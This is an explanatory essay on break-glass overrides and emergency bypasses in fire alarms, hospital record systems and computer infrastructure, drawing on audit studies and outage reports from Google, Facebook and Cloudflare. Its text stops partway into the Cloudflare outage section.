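# Break-glass overrides and emergency bypasses in engineered and safety-critical systems

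## What an override is and what parts it has

An override is a designed way to suspend a system's protective rules or replace an automatic decision with a human one. A protective rule is a restriction or automatic action built into a system to prevent harm, such as the lock on a patient's record or the trip that shuts down a boiler when its pressure gets too high. Hospitals, software companies, chemical plants, factories, airlines and stock exchanges all use overrides. AI developers now face the same design problem in deciding how people can stop an AI system and when an AI agent may step outside its permissions.

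Break-glass access is a familiar kind of override. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by the Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on limiting what each user of a computer system can do, traces the name to fire alarm pulls that tell the user to "break glass in case of emergency". The first street alarms used a locked box instead of glass, according to *False Alarms* (2001), an article in Invention & Technology by Edward N. Singer, a former engineer with the New York City Fire Department. When Moses Farmer and William Channing set up America's first street-alarm system in Boston in 1852, they put the crank inside a heavy locked box and gave the key to a nearby household. Some firemen, watchmen and policemen had keys too. Channing wanted "abundant access" in case of fire and "a sufficient guarantee against its abuse".

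Finding the key to a fire alarm box took time. A passer-by who saw smoke had to look for a policeman, or read the notice on the box and ring a stranger's doorbell, while the building burned. By 1875 one model needed no key, according to Ingenium's museum record *Box, alarm*. But without a keyholder, anyone could raise a false alarm for fun, and each one kept an engine from real fires and risked a collision in a crowded street. Inventors tried to deter pranksters. John Kirby's patent of 1874 put the alarm in a closet that locked the caller in for a set time, and Thomas Yale's of 1899 snapped a handcuff round the caller's wrist that only a fireman could unlock. Both restrained honest callers as well as pranksters. In 1906 Loudoun and Frank Campbell patented a milder deterrent, which schools adopted. The caller had to break a piece of glass before pulling the handle, and the noise would make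 bystanders look round.

Break-glass access immediately grants a user what the system normally refuses, on condition that the use leaves a record and somebody reviews it. This moves the control from before the act to after it. Versions differ in how much the user must do to get access. The American Medical Association (AMA) describes a version for health records in which the user must authenticate again and give a specific reason, and compliance staff track each access. The version that Barrett and colleagues describe bypasses the authorisation system completely.

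### Why designers build exceptions

Anyone who writes a rule in advance has to guess which situations it will apply to, and some of those guesses will be wrong. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, acknowledges in its guidance that its requirements limit the risk of running a plant, but that it is "not possible to address all conceivable events or plant conditions".

Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, gives a more mundane example. An employee with a deadline comes in early and finds that someone has changed the printer's configuration, so nothing prints. The employee could repair the file but has no permission to edit it, and the administrator can't be found. The restriction is usually sensible, but here it causes a missed deadline. Povey argues that security designers consider the risk of granting access but rarely the risk of refusing it.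 He sorts what users try to do into legitimate actions, which the system allows; dangerous actions, which it forbids; and "questionable" actions, which may be proper but need privileges the user does not normally have.

Each of the usual remedies for that middle group has a drawback. The user can ask an administrator, who may be away or busy. The administrator can approve a special program for the task beforehand, but only if somebody foresaw the task. A designer could also loosen the rule, but then everyone has the extra access all the time. In *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, Peisert and Bishop (2010) treat both extremes as security problems, because too little access amounts to a denial of service against people trying to do their jobs, and too much invites breaches. An override keeps the strict rule for ordinary days and lets users go beyond it when they need to.

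### Bypass, interlock and defeat

Engineers use "override" and related terms loosely. The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary*, which lists terms from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, has a single entry for bypass, override, defeat, disable, force, inhibit and muting. The entry covers any action or facility that prevents all or part of the safety system from working.

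A bypass is a state in which a safety function is off or blocked while the process it protects keeps running. An override may put a system into that state, but it doesn't have to. For example, a pilot who takes the controls from an autopilot has overridden it without switching off a safety function. An interlock, such as the door switch on a microwave oven, is a device that prevents an action or forces a stop unless a safe condition holds. The final draft of the international standard on interlocks for machine guards (ISO, 2024) describes a guard that keeps the dangerous parts from running until it closes, and that triggers a stop command if somebody opens it while those parts are moving.

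Defeating means disabling a safeguard without authorisation, usually to make work easier or faster. It seldom takes much skill. ISO's list of handy objects for the purpose includes screws, coins, adhesive tape and string, and counts uncontrolled spare keys as well. A wire across two contacts can be a bypass or a defeat, and an inspector looking at the wire could not tell which. What separates them is whether someone with the authority to do so agreed to it, and whether anyone knows to take it off again. (ISO's own definition turns on something slightly different, whether people end up using the machine in a way its designer did not intend or without the necessary protection. An approved bypass with nothing in its place might well fall under that too.)

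### Releasing and stopping

Some overrides, such as emergency access to a record or an interlock bypass, release a restriction. Others, such as an emergency stop button or a trading halt, stop a process. The two kinds should be treated separately because their errors are nearly opposite.

Using a release when there is no emergency removes protection, often with no other immediate effect. The record is open or the machine runs with its guard up, and the work may even go more smoothly. The harm, if any, comes later, so people have little reason to notice. An unnecessary stop is obvious because it immediately affects identifiable people, for example by halting production or making passengers wait. The effects also differ when an override fails in an emergency, since a failed release prevents someone from taking the right action, while a failed stop lets a harmful process continue.

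*Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things* (2018) describes attacks on automated buildings that show both patterns. An attacker can fake an emergency so that the building unlocks its doors, then walk into restricted areas. This attack works because the release is too easy to trigger. An attacker can also set off the alarms several times in a short period to persuade the administrator that the system is faulty. The administrator then turns the emergency responses off, so the attacker never needs access to the off switch. Emergency stops can also end up disabled, because people tend to avoid or disable stops they find inconvenient, whereas they tend to overuse releases for their convenience.

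A stop override needs a safe state to stop in, so stopping is not always the safer error. An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely, and a hospital that cuts power to a ventilator can harm the patient. One device can also involve both stopping and releasing a restriction. An engineer who bypasses an automatic shutdown releases a restriction that was there to stop the system.

### The six parts

An override, whatever its direction, has six parts: a trigger, an authority, a scope, a compensating measure, a record and a return to normal. If the designer doesn't specify one of these, whoever is present when the override is used will decide it. The emergency release on an electrically locked door is a simple example that has all six.

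The trigger is the condition that justifies use. For a locked door, the condition is that someone has to get out and the lock has not released. Paxton (2019), a maker of door-entry systems, requires an emergency override for cases where the access control does not work. The device cannot check whether the condition holds, so pulling it also opens the door for someone taking a short cut. Other designs require evidence. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025), a proposal for letting residents challenge automated traffic signals, buildings and power systems, would require each override to cite a measurement outside agreed bounds, though it would allow a provisional first step sooner where immediate harm is plausible.

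Authority is the part of an override that determines who may use it. Anyone may open an emergency exit, because checking identity would take time that a person in smoke does not have. Fewer people are authorized where misuse would do more harm. For example, under the New York rules in HealtheConnections' *Break the Glass Emergency Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), only licensed practitioners, emergency medical technicians and people under a practitioner's immediate direction may use break-glass access to open a patient's record. The authority can also be a rule instead of a person, as when an exchange halts trading automatically.

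An override's scope is how much it suspends and for how long. The switch at the door cuts power to one lock. Where crowds may need to leave at once, a link to the fire alarm will usually release the doors together, though in most cases each door still needs its own switch. For health records, *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes "least-necessary disclosure", which gives access only to the part of the record needed in the emergency.

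A compensating measure is temporary protection that stands in for a safety function during a bypass. For example, the emergency pull station described in Security Magazine's *Provides Instant Egress and Alarm Activation* (2015) has two sets of electrical contacts. One cuts power to the lock, which lets anyone come in as well as go out. The other can set off an alarm, which brings a member of staff to watch the door. The alarm contacts do nothing until an installer connects them, and a building owner could easily leave them unconnected because the door opens either way.

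The record lets somebody judge the use afterwards. If the second contact feeds the building's access-control system, that system can log when the door opened, but not who opened it. Old fire alarms had the same limit. The Gamewell alarm in the London Museum's collection sent its location to a central station, where a printer kept a permanent, time-stamped record of the incident that included no name. In 1970 New York tried to identify callers by testing boxes that photographed them, but thieves immediately stole the cameras. Around 1980 the city tried a pad that took the caller's fingerprints. Singer reports that the people caught in the first week were two nine-year-olds, and that the city dropped the project after other people objected, some of them violently.

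Return to normal is the step that restores the protective rule. The pull station is rather well designed for this, because pulling it breaks an acrylic rod that someone must replace before the system will reset, so nobody can quietly push the handle back. A software override with no expiry date leaves no similar reminder that the rule is still suspended.

The override channel is the whole path from a person's decision to its effect, including the authority, the equipment and the record. It can fail for reasons that have little to do with machinery. Paxton warns installers never to fit a red switch at a door, since people could confuse it with the fire alarm; the switches come in green and white. A person who rightly decides to unlock the door but pulls the wrong device will still find it locked.

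### When an override is worth having

Suppose that an override changes the outcome in E true emergencies a year and avoids an average harm of H in each. Suppose too that there are M mistaken or improper uses a year, each doing an average harm of C. Leaving aside the cost of building and maintaining it, the override is worth having when

E × H > M × C

which is the same as saying that the number of bad uses for each true emergency, M/E, has to stay below H/C. If a true emergency is twenty times as costly as a bad use, the override can carry up to twenty bad uses for every good one.

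The table applies this to a street fire alarm box that anybody can open. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Fires a year (E) | Damage avoided per fire (H) | False alarms a year (M) | Cost per false alarm (C) | Net yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional pranks | 4 | $20,000 | 30 | $1,000 | +$50,000 |
| Routine false alarms | 4 | $20,000 | 120 | $1,000 | −$40,000 |
| Occasional pranks, telephones nearby | 4 | $5,000 | 30 | $1,000 | −$10,000 |

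In the second row, people have got into the habit of pulling the handle, and somewhere past 80 false alarms a year the box began to do more harm than good, though the box and the fires are unchanged. In the third row, the pranks are no worse than at the start, but most callers could have telephoned, so the box saves less time at each fire. H measures the override's advantage over the next best route, which is easy to forget when an override has been in place for decades.

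Boston did something similar in the 1970s. The city had pioneered street alarms, but it began removing boxes in areas with many false alarms, when telephones and automatic alarms were already reporting more of the fires. New York tried to follow, but a dispute arose over whether it was fair to remove boxes where some residents had no telephone. In the table's terms, H was still high on those streets, and New York kept some of the boxes it had meant to remove.

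The sum is a simplification because it treats the four quantities as independent. If repeated false alarms make crews slower to respond, H falls as M rises. In the invented example, a drop in H from $20,000 to $15,000 lowers the break-even point from 80 false alarms to 60. C can also rise if reviewers approve every use without scrutiny and so miss the harmful ones. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture that values auditing, reviews can become this lax and break-glass use can become routine. One way this happens is through what sociologists call the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own rules. An average is also a poor guide to a rare misuse with ruinous consequences.

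For this reason Povey would allow generous access only where an administrator can undo what the user did. Reversibility keeps C low, and Povey also assumes that the need will be infrequent and that users are generally trustworthy. He thinks this approach suits health care, where people share work and time is short, better than accounting systems, where the risk of fraud outweighs the benefit. His view of health care holds better for mistaken edits to a record than for reading one, since an administrator can't make someone forget what they have read.

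A designer can also reduce M directly. At Google, teams may review the past week's break-glass events together, and Barrett and colleagues observe that when a specific task requires such access, it often means the normal tools need a safer way to do it. Adding a safer way removes a class of uses from M and leaves the override for emergencies.

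## Emergency access to medical records

Hospitals usually grant access to patient records by job. Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to roles such as ward nurse or radiographer, and employees get the permissions of their roles. *Health Information System Role-Based Access Control Current Security Trends and Challenges* divides a request into identification, authentication and authorization. Users state who they are, prove it with something like a password or fingerprint, and can then do only what their roles allow. Role-based control is easy to administer because when a nurse changes wards, the administrator changes the nurse's role instead of the permissions on thousands of records.

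Access based on fixed roles can fail when a patient needs care from another department. If a patient on an orthopaedic ward develops chest pain at night, the system may deny access to the on-call cardiologist, who works for a different department. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access control in hospitals, describes a newer scheme called decision-based access, in which a referral or planned appointment opens the record to the staff who will carry it out, and the access lapses afterwards. This handles expected cases better, but someone has to register the decision first, and a night-time emergency often starts before anyone has done so.

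A hospital's access rules can be both too tight and too loose. Hystad cites a survey by Andresen and Aasland (2008) of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers. Of these, 26.5% said that a lack of access had kept them from doing a task, and 17.6% admitted opening a record at least once without a professional reason. When access and privacy conflict, health care tends to favour access. Rostad argues in the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) that the availability of information comes before privacy in a crisis, so clinicians need a way to bypass the rules.

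### From refusal to review

*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) describes an override for genetic reports at São João hospital in Porto. Portuguese law reserves genetic information for staff whose specialty deals directly with genetics, so the hospital keeps a list of people who may open these reports. When anyone else tries to open one, a window warns them about the procedure, the law behind it and the possible consequences. They must then give a reason, either by choosing one of two prepared sentences (that they belong or should belong to the authorised group, or that the report is urgent) or by writing their own. The system then opens the report and logs the event. A system of this kind can also alert a responsible person, who may investigate whether the access was justified.

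According to Hystad, Norwegian systems commonly restrict an override by opening only part of the record at a time, ending the access after a set period and making the user retype a password. DIPS, the record system that most Norwegian health regions use, has two overrides. The general override is for legitimate work that the rules do not provide for, such as answering an enquiry from a patient's relatives, and staff pick a reason from a list. The emergency override requires a written explanation, and national guidance tells hospitals to follow up every use of it as a deviation.

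A temporary grant of access can extend to more people than intended. In 2014 Norway's Auditor General (Riksrevisjonen) examined four hospital trusts. The resulting report, *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, describes how, after one employee at the University Hospital of North Norway used the general override, other staff could also read the record for 24 hours without giving a reason of their own.

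The HIPAA Security Rule, at 45 CFR 164.312(a)(2)(ii), requires US health care organisations to establish procedures for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency, but it does not specify their design. A break-glass button would satisfy this requirement, and an emergency administrator account might too. Connecting for Health's *Auditing Access to and Use of a Health Information Exchange* (2006) points out that the rule also requires organisations to "regularly review" records of system activity, though the rule does not specify how often.

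The functional model for health record systems published by HL7, an organisation that writes standards for health software, requires a log entry for every successful break-glass access. The entry must give the organisation, system, triggering event, date and time, network address, rationale and, if known, the user's identity. A hospital that logged only successful accesses would not learn how many people saw the warning and turned back, which happened in nearly half of all attempts in Porto.

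In a draft standard on audit trails for health records, ISO treats log analysis as the primary means of access control in unforeseen and emergency cases, so those cases have hardly any access control if nobody analyses the log.

### Policies that expect exceptions

A plain access rule has two answers, permit and deny. Several computer scientists have tried to write the exception into the policy itself.

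Povey's 1999 model of optimistic security adds a third answer, which is to permit an action first and judge it later. Povey treats a questionable action as a "partially formed transaction", which may leave the data in an improper state that a compensating change can repair.

Brucker and Petritsch (2009) added degrees of emergency. Their model orders policies from the everyday one to increasingly permissive ones and links them to emergency levels. A request that fails under the everyday policy can succeed under a more permissive one if the matching level is active, and each level can require actions such as notifying a supervisor. For example, a hospital could let ward doctors see medication lists at a low level and whole records during a cardiac arrest. But somebody has to define the levels beforehand and decide who may declare one, which brings back some of the guesswork that overrides are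 meant to avoid.

Rumpole, a policy language that Marinovic and colleagues introduced in 2011, takes account of why the system refused access. A plain rule typically treats an unconfirmed fact as false. Rumpole uses a four-valued logic, in which a statement can be true, false, unknown or contradictory. The following invented policy is much simpler than real Rumpole code, but it shows how the extra values are used. D means the user is a doctor, T means the user has a proper care relationship with the patient, and R means the user has given a reason.

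- Permit if D ∧ (T is true).
- Permit for four hours, log and review if D ∧ (T is unknown) ∧ R.
- Permit for one hour, log and alert the ward immediately if D ∧ (T is contradictory) ∧ R.
- Otherwise deny.

For the cardiologist called to the orthopaedic ward, T is unknown because nobody has registered the consultation. A plain rule would refuse them as it would a stranger, but this policy grants access once they give a reason. If the ward's list shows the cardiologist on duty but the staff register shows that they left last month, T is contradictory. Someone may have stolen a login, so the ward should be told immediately. If the patient has barred this doctor, perhaps a former spouse, T is false and access is refused. Refusal could be fatal if no other doctor is in the building, and DIPS lets hospitals allow selected users to open blocked documents for patient safety.

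*Heart disease severity level identification system on Hyperledger consortium network* describes an emergency policy for records held on a blockchain, a database that several organisations share. To read a record, a user must be an approved member of the organisation, and an emergency team must have set the duration, start and end of the access. All these conditions must be met, so if the team forgets to enter the end time, even a qualified doctor can't read the record.

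*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, the 2026 proposal for least-necessary disclosure, relies less on the user's stated reason for access. Its software infers the kind of emergency from evidence and creates a signed token that specifies which records may be disclosed and until when. The component that controls the records then enforces those limits. A snooper therefore gains less from giving a vague or dishonest reason, but a mistaken inference could hide a document the doctor needs.

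### What hospital logs show

All of these designs depend on overrides being rare enough to check. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined a hospital record system's access logs and found that staff used exceptional access too often and too widely for it to count as exceptional. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the recorded reasons were ready-made or uninformative.

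Hystad reports from Rostad's analysis of eight hospitals in central Norway that the general override accounted for 17% of all record openings in one month, while staff used the emergency override only 67 times. Hystad also gives a count of 54,096 for the general override. Dividing each count by its stated percentage gives very different totals, so the 54,096 may be a count of patients, not openings. At Rikshospitalet in Oslo, an earlier project found that the general override accounted for about 15% of opened documents, and that a third of its most frequent users did not consciously choose a reason. Of 17 heavy users interviewed, about half found the override irritating and the rest said you get used to it, much as doctors do with drug alerts.

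Staff rarely use the emergency override, which is encouraging, but this is probably due in large part to the general override, which covers ordinary gaps in the rules. The hospital in Porto had a single override for both purposes. Ferreira and colleagues compared the 18 months before the hospital introduced it with the 44 months after.

| | Before (Nov 2007 – Apr 2009) | After (May 2009 – Dec 2012) |
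|---|---|---|
| Genetic reports available | 2,875 | 7,774 |
| Accesses by authorised staff | 159 | 567 |
| Attempts by other staff | 842 | 5,608 |
| Attempts by other staff that succeeded | 842 | 3,071 |

After the change, unlisted staff abandoned 45% of their attempts when they saw the warning. Ferreira and colleagues count these as unauthorised accesses prevented, which seems to overstate the number prevented. In 93% of the abandoned attempts, the user closed the browser instead of pressing the button to decline, and the three heaviest users of the override also often abandoned attempts. Some users may have closed the window and tried again, while others may have needed the report and gone without it.

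Successful accesses by unlisted staff rose from about 47 a month to 70, but the number of available reports grew much faster, so accesses per report fell by a little under half. That rate is a better measure of the warning's effect than the monthly total. The warning probably deterred people, although newer reports may have attracted less interest than older ones.

Authorised staff made only 9% of the attempts after the change, so the list of authorised staff was probably wrong. The reasons users gave support this. Of the 1,008 explanations that users wrote themselves, 525 said that the user was the patient's doctor and had requested the test. One frequent user claimed 131 times in four years to belong, or to deserve to belong, to the authorised group. Another wrote 124 times, in the same words, that they had requested the test. The hospital should have either added these users to the list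 or stopped them, depending on whether their claims were true. They kept giving the same answers for four years, which suggests that nobody acted on them.

Asking users to give a reason for emergency access is of little use if the software accepts any entry. In Porto, six answers were blank, although the system was supposed to require a reason. In Norway, Riksrevisjonen, the national audit office, found that users could enter any word or even a single character.

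Informative reasons for overrides help hospitals repair their access rules. Rostad and Edsberg started from the reasons they found to work out how staff could get the same access without an exception. But a hospital can also reduce overrides by letting everyone see more, so a fall in overrides doesn't prove that the rules have improved. Hystad reports that Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway gave wider access than it had originally wanted, partly because staff found the exceptions cumbersome. In *Deficiencies in how healthcare providers control staff access to patient journal data*, Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY, announced fines of SEK 2.5 million to SEK 30 million for seven providers that had not limited access to what staff strictly needed, and access that broad would leave very few overrides to log.

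### How much a reviewer can catch

None of the four Norwegian trusts systematically checked its logs on its own initiative. The few checks they made were mostly at patients' request, and Riksrevisjonen concluded that whether a trust discovered snooping would be almost a matter of chance. The volume of log records is a large part of the problem. The University of Michigan Health System collected over 4 million access log records in one week, according to Fabbri and LeFevre's *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011).

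Reviewing only the overrides leaves fewer cases to check, but still many. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 overrides a month, 1% of them improper, and each review takes five minutes. Suppose also, optimistically, that the reviewer recognises every improper override on sight. The hospital can spare 50 hours a month, enough for 600 reviews. It can choose those 600 at random or use a filter that selects suspicious cases. In this invented example, the filter's 600 selections include 60 of the 100 improper overrides.

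| Method | Reviews | Hours | Improper overrides found | Proper overrides reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | 833 | 100 | 9,900 |
| Random sample | 600 | 50 | about 6 | about 594 |
| Targeted sample | 600 | 50 | 60 | 540 |

Reviewing every override would take five or six full-time reviewers. Targeted review finds ten times as many improper overrides as random sampling for the same effort, but nine out of ten of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. If the stated reason is just "urgent" and the reviewer has to reconstruct what happened from the patient's notes, a review might take ten minutes, which would halve the size of both samples.

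Random review lets the hospital estimate the overall rate of improper overrides, which a targeted sample cannot do. If reviewers find 6 in a random sample of 600, the true rate is probably between 0.4% and 2.2%. Random review can also catch kinds of misuse that the filter's designers didn't anticipate. It works better against repeat offenders than the table suggests, because if someone makes 12 improper overrides, there is about a 52% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. It would make sense to spend some of the review hours on each method.

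Fabbri and LeFevre's filter looks for an innocent explanation of each access, such as an appointment between the patient and the doctor who opened the record, and leaves the unexplained ones for a person to examine. Such explanations could account for over 94% of accesses, according to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026), a review of ways to detect improper access. At 4 million records a week, the remaining 6% would still leave 240,000 to examine. The filter can also miss improper access by someone who has a legitimate connection to the patient, such as a nurse who treats a neighbour and reads an old psychiatric note out of curiosity.

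The same review describes a 2014 system by Menon and colleagues that uses the behaviour of similar users to predict which patients a user would look up, and flags lookups that don't fit. It used data from a single site and ignored details such as the time of day. The review found no validated metrics in this early research, so it is hard to tell whether one filter works better than another.

A pilot at Oslo University Hospital cut the number of lookups to review much further. Hystad reports that its software scored about 7.3 million record lookups against eight patterns that might indicate snooping. 150 lookups scored especially high, and clinic managers passed 29 of those on for further handling. At five minutes each, a person could review the 150 in under two working days. The pilot shows that a filter can make the work manageable, but it doesn't show how much snooping the filter missed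 among the millions of lookups with lower scores.

### Warning staff after improper access

Detecting improper access is useful only if the hospital acts on it. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) tested one of the mildest responses available, a warning email. Over seven months in 2018, the monitoring system at a large US academic medical center flagged 444 employees who had opened records of patients they were not treating and had no permission to see. The center emailed 219 of them the night they were flagged, saying it knew they had opened a patient's record for no apparent work reason and that unauthorized access violates privacy. It did not contact the other 225, and it disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

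Of the warned employees, 4 (2%) committed another violation during the trial, compared with 90 (40%) of those who received no email. The unwarned group committed 326 further violations. This is a very large effect for one email, and it doesn't rest on software flags alone, since the researchers report that later checks confirmed all the accesses as real breaches.

The journal article calls the trial nonrandomized, but its methods section says the employees who got the email were randomly selected. MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the trial's registration, calls it randomized and lists Protenus as the lead sponsor. Protenus sells software that monitors access to patient records, and one of the three authors worked there. The methods section also contains a sentence about comparing Medicaid costs between nonprofit and for-profit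 hospitals, which presumably belongs to a different paper. None of this accounts for a gap of 2% against 40%, but a replication by researchers without a commercial interest would be welcome.

The trial did not directly test break-glass access, because these employees had opened records without permission and without invoking an emergency. Nearly all the repeat violations in the unwarned group, 313 of 326, involved the same patient as before. The email therefore mostly stopped people from returning to the same patient's record, and it might be less effective against someone who browses many. The trial also cannot separate the effect of being reminded of the rule from that of learning that someone is watching. If staff are mainly responding to being watched, some may look for ways to avoid detection. Riksrevisjonen found employees lending each other their logins in two of the four trusts it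 examined, which would make a log identify the wrong person.

Monitoring can also deter people from opening records they ought to read. In Andresen and Aasland's survey, 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log would record it. In a later survey of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, also cited by Hystad, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them in this way. An email sent only to people with no apparent work reason for an access should deter fewer people who need a record than a stern warning that everybody has to click through, but the trial did not measure whether anyone avoided opening a record they needed.

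## Emergency accounts and recovery paths in computer infrastructure

A hospital's break-glass button works only while the record system is running. Engineers who run computer infrastructure must also plan for failures of the login system itself, which can lock out the people who would repair it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Identity and access management* (2026), part of the Australian government's security manual, describes privileged accounts as those that can alter or circumvent security controls. An ordinary account might let someone read email and edit documents, while a privileged one might let them create users, change a firewall or turn off logging. Both people and software, including AI agents, can hold privileged accounts. Attackers often target these accounts because a single one may give access to a whole system.

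For this reason, organisations try to keep privileges switched off until someone needs them. Microsoft recommends "just-in-time" access, in which an administrator is eligible for a powerful role but activates it only for a particular job. Activation may require a code on a phone or a colleague's approval. These steps make theft harder, but each can fail. According to Microsoft's guidance on emergency accounts, a phone network outage may stop codes from arriving, the outside service a company uses to identify its staff may go down, or the last person with full administrative rights may leave.

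An emergency account, also called a break-glass account, avoids these steps. The operator creates it in advance, gives it the highest privileges permanently and uses it only when ordinary accounts don't work.

### Keeping an emergency account ready

Many organisations manage their logins through Microsoft's Entra ID. Microsoft recommends that they keep at least two emergency accounts, which should share as little as possible with the ordinary ones. The accounts should exist only in Microsoft's cloud, so that a fault in the organisation's own servers can't disable them. If administrators normally sign in with a phone app, the emergency accounts should use something else, such as a physical security key. Administrators should also exempt the emergency accounts from any policy that blocks sign-ins, for instance from unapproved devices, because a mistake in such a policy may have caused the emergency.

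Emergency account credentials must not expire, and automatic clean-up must not remove them for lack of use. This can conflict with ordinary security rules. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to disable privileged access after 45 days of inactivity, while Microsoft recommends testing emergency accounts at least every 90 days. An organisation that followed both rules and tested only every 90 days would disable its emergency account 45 days before the next test.

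Microsoft advises keeping the credentials in fireproof safes at separate locations, where several members of the administration team can reach them. A shared account's log doesn't identify the person using it. The Australian manual therefore calls for organisations to document who used the account, why, and what they did. Microsoft also allows individual emergency accounts, which make people more accountable and let them work remotely but add more credentials to protect.

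Under the Australian rules, one custodian knows the credentials. If anyone else uses them, the custodian changes them and tests the new ones, because a mistake during the change could make the account unusable without anyone noticing until a crisis. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends changing credentials every 90 days, and immediately after personnel changes. It warns that organisations which skip testing may find out during an emergency that a credential has expired, an account is disabled or the alerts don't work.

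Microsoft's sample alert notifies other administrators by email and text message whenever someone signs in to an emergency account. These accounts have no routine use, so a reviewer can examine every sign-in, which would not be possible in a hospital with thousands of overrides a month. The reviewer first decides whether the sign-in was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and then checks what the user did.

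That second check is harder. Barrett and colleagues point out that a record of someone opening an interactive session, in which they can type any command, doesn't show what they did in it. Knowledgeable insiders can also easily evade many session-recording tools. An alert is therefore better evidence that someone opened a session than of what they changed.

Microsoft used to tell organisations to exclude emergency accounts from multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and to configure a different mechanism instead. Practical 365 reports that the accounts are no longer exempt. NVISO (2024) reported that from 15 October 2024 Microsoft would require multifactor authentication for every sign-in to its main administration sites, including those from emergency accounts. A second factor protects against a stolen password, but it is one more thing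 that can fail. A physical key is a reasonable compromise because it doesn't need a phone signal.

In Google's guidelines for break-glass access, Barrett and colleagues recommend generally restricting it to the engineering teams responsible for keeping a service running, monitoring every use and having those teams test it regularly. Google normally gives users no extra privileges for being inside the company's network, a policy known as zero trust. The emergency bypass for this policy works only from "panic rooms", which have additional physical access controls. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge the irony of making this bypass depend on the user's location.

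Google's emergency credentials also have to work without the ordinary login services. *Design for Recovery*, another chapter of the Google book, by Joyner, McCune and colleagues, explains the resulting tradeoff in how long the credentials last. Short-lived credentials are usually safer because a stolen one soon stops working, but if they expire during an outage, engineers are locked out in the middle of the repair. Emergency credentials therefore have to outlast any outage the company expects, even though this gives a thief more time to use them.

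### Why standing credentials attract attackers

A 2023 break-in at Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, shows the danger of leaving supposedly unused credentials in place. In October, intruders compromised Okta, which manages logins for other companies, and used a token taken from it to enter Cloudflare's systems. Cloudflare detected them more than 24 hours before Okta warned it. But it failed to replace one service token and three service account credentials that had leaked in the Okta breach, because it assumed they were unused, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloudflare Hacked Following Okta Compromise*.

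Cloudflare's *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* describes an intrusion that used four credentials. The intruder explored the company's internal wiki and bug database from 14 November, returned on 22 November to establish persistent access, and reached its source code system. The intruder also tried and failed to enter a server with access to a data centre in São Paulo that was not yet in operation. Cloudflare ended the access on 24 November.

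These were service credentials, which let one program connect to another, not emergency accounts. But a credential with no daily user can stay valid unnoticed for a long time, and emergency accounts are rarely used. They also have higher privileges than most service accounts. Joyner and colleagues similarly warn about special accounts that bypass the system for cancelling credentials, such as those giving senior employees direct access. An attacker who captures one could make that whole system ineffective.

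Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloudflare Suffers Breach After Failing to Rotate Stolen Okta Credentials* reports that Cloudflare credited its zero-trust controls with limiting the intruder's movement. Cloudflare sells zero-trust products, so it has an interest in crediting them, but the failed attempt on the São Paulo server is consistent with its explanation. Two years later, similar controls hindered Cloudflare's own engineers.

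### When a fault disables the repair tools

A circular dependency exists when a system depends on something that also depends on it. This may have no visible effect while both parts are working, but after a failure, neither can start without the other.

Microsoft's guidance gives an example of how an organisation can lock itself out without any equipment failing. Every administrator is eligible for a powerful role, but none has activated it, and activation requires approval. If nobody has named an approver, the active administrators approve requests by default. Because there are no active administrators, nobody can approve the first activation.

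A recovery path can depend on the system it is meant to restore, as Google found in 2012. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company told thousands of employees that the WiFi password on its commuter buses had changed. The rush to look it up overloaded the internal password manager, which had been built for a small group of administrators, and the backup copy then failed in the same way. The service had run for five years without an outage, so the engineer on call had no experience with such a failure. Restarting it required a smart card, which was in a safe whose combination was stored in the password manager, and engineers eventually used a power drill to open the safe.

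Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 was a much larger case of the same kind of problem. Facebook (2021) explains that engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command meant to assess the capacity of its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. An audit tool should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug. Facebook's address servers, which tell the rest of the internet where to find its sites, were programmed to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres. This is sensible when one location has a fault, since traffic can go to another, but in this case every location withdrew at once.

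Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres over the network, and the separate connection meant for such cases was down too. Many of their diagnostic tools also depended on the DNS servers. Facebook sent people to the buildings, where strict physical security slowed them down. The equipment was also designed to be hard to modify, even for someone with physical access. The outage began at around 11:39 a.m. Eastern Time and ended that evening, according to Communications of the ACM.

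Facebook had practised for major failures with "storm" drills, which deliberately took services, data centres or whole regions offline. The drills helped its engineers restore services gradually, without a power surge or more crashes. But none had simulated losing the entire backbone, so the company had practised restarting services without practising how to regain access to its systems.

### Cloudflare's two outages

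Cloudflare's failure on 18 November 2025 began with a change to database permissions, as the company's chief executive explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). Cloudflare regularly produces a file listing the traits its software uses to tell automated visitors from people. After the change, the database query used to generate this file returned duplicate entries, and the file doubled in size. The traffic-handling software allowed at most 200 traits and crashed when the file exceeded that limit.

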